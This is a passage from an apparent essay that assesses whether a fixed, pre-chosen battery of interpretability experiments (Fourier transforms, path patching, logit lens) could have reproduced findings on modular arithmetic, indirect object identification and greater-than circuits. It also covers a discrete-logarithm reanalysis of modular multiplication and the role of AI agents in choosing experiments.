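There was a good case for one, because the task is periodic (adding 113 to either number changes nothing) and plots of circles were already in print. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, January 2022) included a plot of a network's output weights in which the numbers formed a loop, each next to the one 8 larger. A wave with a frequency other than 1 produces this kind of spacing. In the network that Nanda and colleagues later analysed, for example, numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle at frequency 14, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn.

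Liu, Kitouni and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of a transformer's embedding at several stages of training in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (May 2022). Structure emerged in the plots as the network began to generalise. A Fourier transform of the embedding also takes very little compute, because it is a single matrix multiplication.

The best evidence on the other side is what Liu and colleagues did with their plots. They measured structure by counting parallelograms, meaning sets of four numbers with i + j = m + n whose embeddings satisfy

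Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ

This works for ordinary addition, where the embeddings can lie evenly spaced along a line. It generally fails on a circle, where pairs with the same sum usually have different midpoints. Liu and colleagues noted that the measure might need changing for networks that divide the circle into "pizza slices". A skilled team had seen the circles and still published a different test, so a battery written that summer could easily have included the parallelogram count and left out the Fourier transform.

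Someone might have thought of the transform from theory, without any plots. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (January 2023) derives weights made of cosine waves that solve modular addition exactly. But it discusses Nanda's 2022 post, so it doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the transform without that post.

On balance, a broad battery should have included a Fourier transform, but a real one might well not have. The verdicts depend on that one entry:

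| Finding | Without a Fourier transform | With one |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers lie on circles | Reached | Reached |
| The network uses only a few frequencies | In part, from repeating patterns in the heat maps | Reached |
| The network adds angles | Missed | In part, because someone has to recognise the trigonometric identities in the coefficients |
| The algorithm forms before test accuracy jumps | In part, from changes in the embedding during training | Reached, by reanalysing the saved copies |

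The last verdict relies on the saved copies of the weights. The researchers couldn't compute restricted and excluded loss until they knew the key frequencies, but they could then use those copies without training anything again.

### Indirect object identification

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Reached | The logit lens shows which heads raise the right name, and attention plots show that they attend to it |
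| Negative name movers | Reached | The same sweeps show heads that attend to the name and lower its logit |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | Reached | Attention plots show their patterns, and the random-token scores pick out most of them |
| S-inhibition heads | In part | Patching shows that they matter, but not that they act on the name movers' queries |
| Separate token and position signals | Missed | The obvious altered prompts change both signals together |
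| Backup name movers | Missed | They appear only when the three name movers are off together |
| Averages without the repeated-name clue | In part | The battery could have exposed the problem but probably not included the remedy |

The logit lens is essential here because it measures what each head writes in the intact model. In a knockout, the backup heads can compensate for the removed name movers, which makes the name movers' contribution look smaller than it is.

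The S-inhibition heads are a borderline case. A longer list of experiments would include patching each head in turn and recording how the attention of every later head changes. This would cover all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, including the pairs in which one of the four S-inhibition heads shifts a name mover's attention. The experiment needs no method newer than 2020. However, it would not show whether the influence was direct or passed through other heads, and a person would still have to find the relevant pairs.

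A battery fixed in advance could easily have missed that the token signal and the position signal are separate. The most natural altered prompt changes which name occurs twice, from "Mary and John … John" to "Mary and John … Mary", which reverses both signals at once. Sentences with three unrelated names remove both. To separate them, the battery would also need prompts that swap the order of the first two names. These are easy to generate, but there was little reason to use them as patching sources before anyone suspected that position mattered.

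A fixed list would probably have used the team's first choice of averages. The output would have included both the misleading knockouts and the patching results that contradicted them, but someone would have had to notice the conflict and choose a better set of sentences to average over.

### Greater-than

The battery would have reached nearly everything in this study. After identifying MLPs 8 to 11 in the first sweep, Hanna and colleagues patched routes through only those four. By a simple count, that takes 542 measurements, one for each connection from a head or MLP into one of the four. Covering all 12 MLPs takes 1,002. The team could have run all 1,002 alongside the first sweep, without knowing which MLPs mattered.

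| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heads pass the start year to the late MLPs | Reached | Path patching, attention plots and the logit lens all show it |
| MLPs 9 to 11 raise later years | Reached | The logit lens shows it directly |
| MLP 8 works mainly through later MLPs | Reached | A battery can measure direct and indirect effects for every component |
| Early MLPs and heads supply the start year | Reached | The same sweeps can cover the heads' queries, keys and values |
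| Many neurons share the comparison | Reached | The logit lens works on every neuron |
| The years lie in order inside the model | Reached | PCA shows it, though neither approach establishes that the order matters |
| The circuit also runs on prompts that call for earlier years | In part | The list would need the right prompts |

MLP 8's odd logit-lens result is an example of a surprise that a battery would have prevented. If the battery had measured direct and indirect effects for every MLP, its results would already have included the explanation.

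The choice of prompts is harder to foresee. A list that tested greater-than would probably include some prompts that call for a smaller number, but GPT-2 handled these inconsistently. After "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", its predictions were spread roughly evenly on both sides of YY, and it relied on other heads and MLPs. With "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", it used the greater-than circuit and gave larger numbers, which are wrong for years BC. A designer who had picked only the first prompt would have concluded that GPT-2 uses the circuit only when it should.

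Whole-circuit tests would still have needed a second round.

### What a battery could include today

The greater-than battery does so well largely because Wang and colleagues had already invented path patching. Other results have also supplied tests that later batteries can include. A battery for the name task today could routinely swap the order of the names, compare several kinds of average, and patch the routes between every pair of heads, which makes 28,512 routes if queries, keys and values are tested separately. It could also repeat the sweep with the strongest heads switched off to find any backup heads, but that would take another round.

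The Fourier transform has become routine in the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trains an image-generating model to do modular addition with pictures. It applies PCA to find circles, then follows the Fourier analysis of Nanda and colleagues to check how the model computes the sum. Nanda took weeks to work out that analysis, but other researchers can now pick it up from a paper and use it as a test.

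But a routine test can fail without appearing to. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) built two standard measures from the Fourier transform and applied them across several modular operations. One, which measures how few frequencies dominate, tracked grokking well for addition. For multiplication, the better indicator was the other, which detects a bias towards cosine or sine waves. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), the study found that multiplication used all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm.

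Nguyen argues that the mess came from the choice of waves. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so each can be relabelled with its exponent, known as its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. A network that adds exponents should have an embedding that is periodic in the exponent, and that pattern looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

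Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication and ran the analysis both ways:

| Measure | Numbers in the usual order | Numbers ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding in a few frequencies (0 = even, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

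The result held for ten prime moduli and, with modulus 113, for about 80% of random initializations. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network adds exponents is weaker than the evidence for the addition algorithm. The result is still strong evidence that the standard test had hidden the structure.

The right test was arguably available by early 2023, when *A Toy Model of Universality* called Fourier transforms "specific to the modular addition task" and extended the analysis to other groups. That framework covers the numbers from 1 to 112, because they form a group under multiplication modulo 113. A broad battery could therefore have included the right test in 2024, but only if its designer had noticed that the framework applied.

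### The hindsight objection

Restricting each battery to methods already in print keeps out later inventions, but it doesn't settle which of the hundreds of published methods someone would have picked. Hanna and colleagues describe probing as a particularly popular method. A probe is a small model trained to extract information from a larger model's internal vectors, and it can find information that the larger model never uses. A real battery from 2022 would probably have contained several probes, though none of the four mechanisms depended on one. Someone who already knows the results can easily choose to leave probes out and put a Fourier transform in.

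This objection is strongest for modular addition and weakest for greater-than, because the designers there had a recent procedure to copy. A fairer test would be to write a battery now for a behaviour nobody has analysed, run it, and compare the results with those of a team that can choose its experiments as it goes.

Someone also has to interpret the output and notice what is odd. The first circular plot came out in January 2022, and Nanda did not publish the algorithm until that August. More plots would not necessarily have shortened the wait. Olsson and colleagues noticed that the ranking of small and large models by learning speed reverses at the bump in the loss. They had the data for every model in the comparison but still list the reversal among their unexplained curiosities.

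### What the battery has in its favour

These objections concern how experiments are chosen and interpreted, and don't show that the experiments have to run in sequence. Experiments on small models take little compute, and researchers can store the results and study them later. In a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda describes how Eric Michaud took the two directions that form a circle at the end of training, looked at the embedding along them at the start of training, and found that it was already somewhat circular. Nobody could have chosen those directions in advance, but with saved weights, the check needed no new training run.

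Choosing experiments one at a time also misses things. Wang and colleagues' completeness test showed that their circuit lacked something they could not identify, and they didn't have time to run the weight checks they wanted on the duplicate-token and induction heads. A program could have run standard weight tests on every head while the team worked on something else.

Testing a wider range of models would also help. Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data, and their account broadly held up. But they did not hold the attention weights fixed, the change that led Zhong and colleagues to the Pizza algorithm. A list with more kinds of variation might have led to the algorithm sooner, although the designer would again have had to think of fixing the attention weights.

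### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who doubt that a battery can replace a series of chosen experiments may be making any of three claims: that the experiments must be sequential, that choosing them takes judgement, or that an autonomous agent must do the choosing. An autonomous agent here means an AI system that designs its own experiments. Each claim can be true without the others, as these procedures illustrate:

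| Procedure | Does a later step wait for an earlier result? | What determines the experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | No | A formula |
| ACDC | Yes | A fixed rule |
| Fourier analysis of a new task | Not necessarily | A person's choice of waves |
| Wang and colleagues' test of the two signals | Yes | A team's explanation of earlier results |
| An AI agent that revises its hypotheses | Yes | The agent |

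The first claim is true of some experiments, such as the joint knockout of the name movers. But finding most of the components in the verdict tables did not require waiting for earlier results.

The second claim is better supported, though judgement doesn't have to come between experiments. In a battery, much of it comes at the start, in choosing the prompts, the averages and the form of the Fourier transform, and the rest comes at the end, in interpreting the results. Nguyen's correction depended heavily on judgement and hardly at all on the order of the experiments. ACDC, by contrast, runs thousands of sequential tests with no judgement between them.

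There is little evidence for the third claim. People chose the experiments in all four investigations, so an AI agent was not necessary, though agents may still be useful. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that proposes competing explanations of a feature inside a model, tests them on prompts designed for that purpose, and revises them. It produced better explanations than a system that wrote each explanation in a single pass, in Google's Gemma 2 models and in transformers with most of their weights set to zero.

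That comparison suggests that testing an explanation works better than guessing once. It doesn't show that an agent has to choose the tests, because running the same fixed tests on every explanation might have worked as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an agent against a fixed set of experiments and found no clear advantage for the agent.

An agent should have its best chance where no rule exists yet, as in 2022 for the second sweep that found the backup heads. It is hard to test now whether an AI agent would have thought of that sweep at the time, because current models' training data includes the result.
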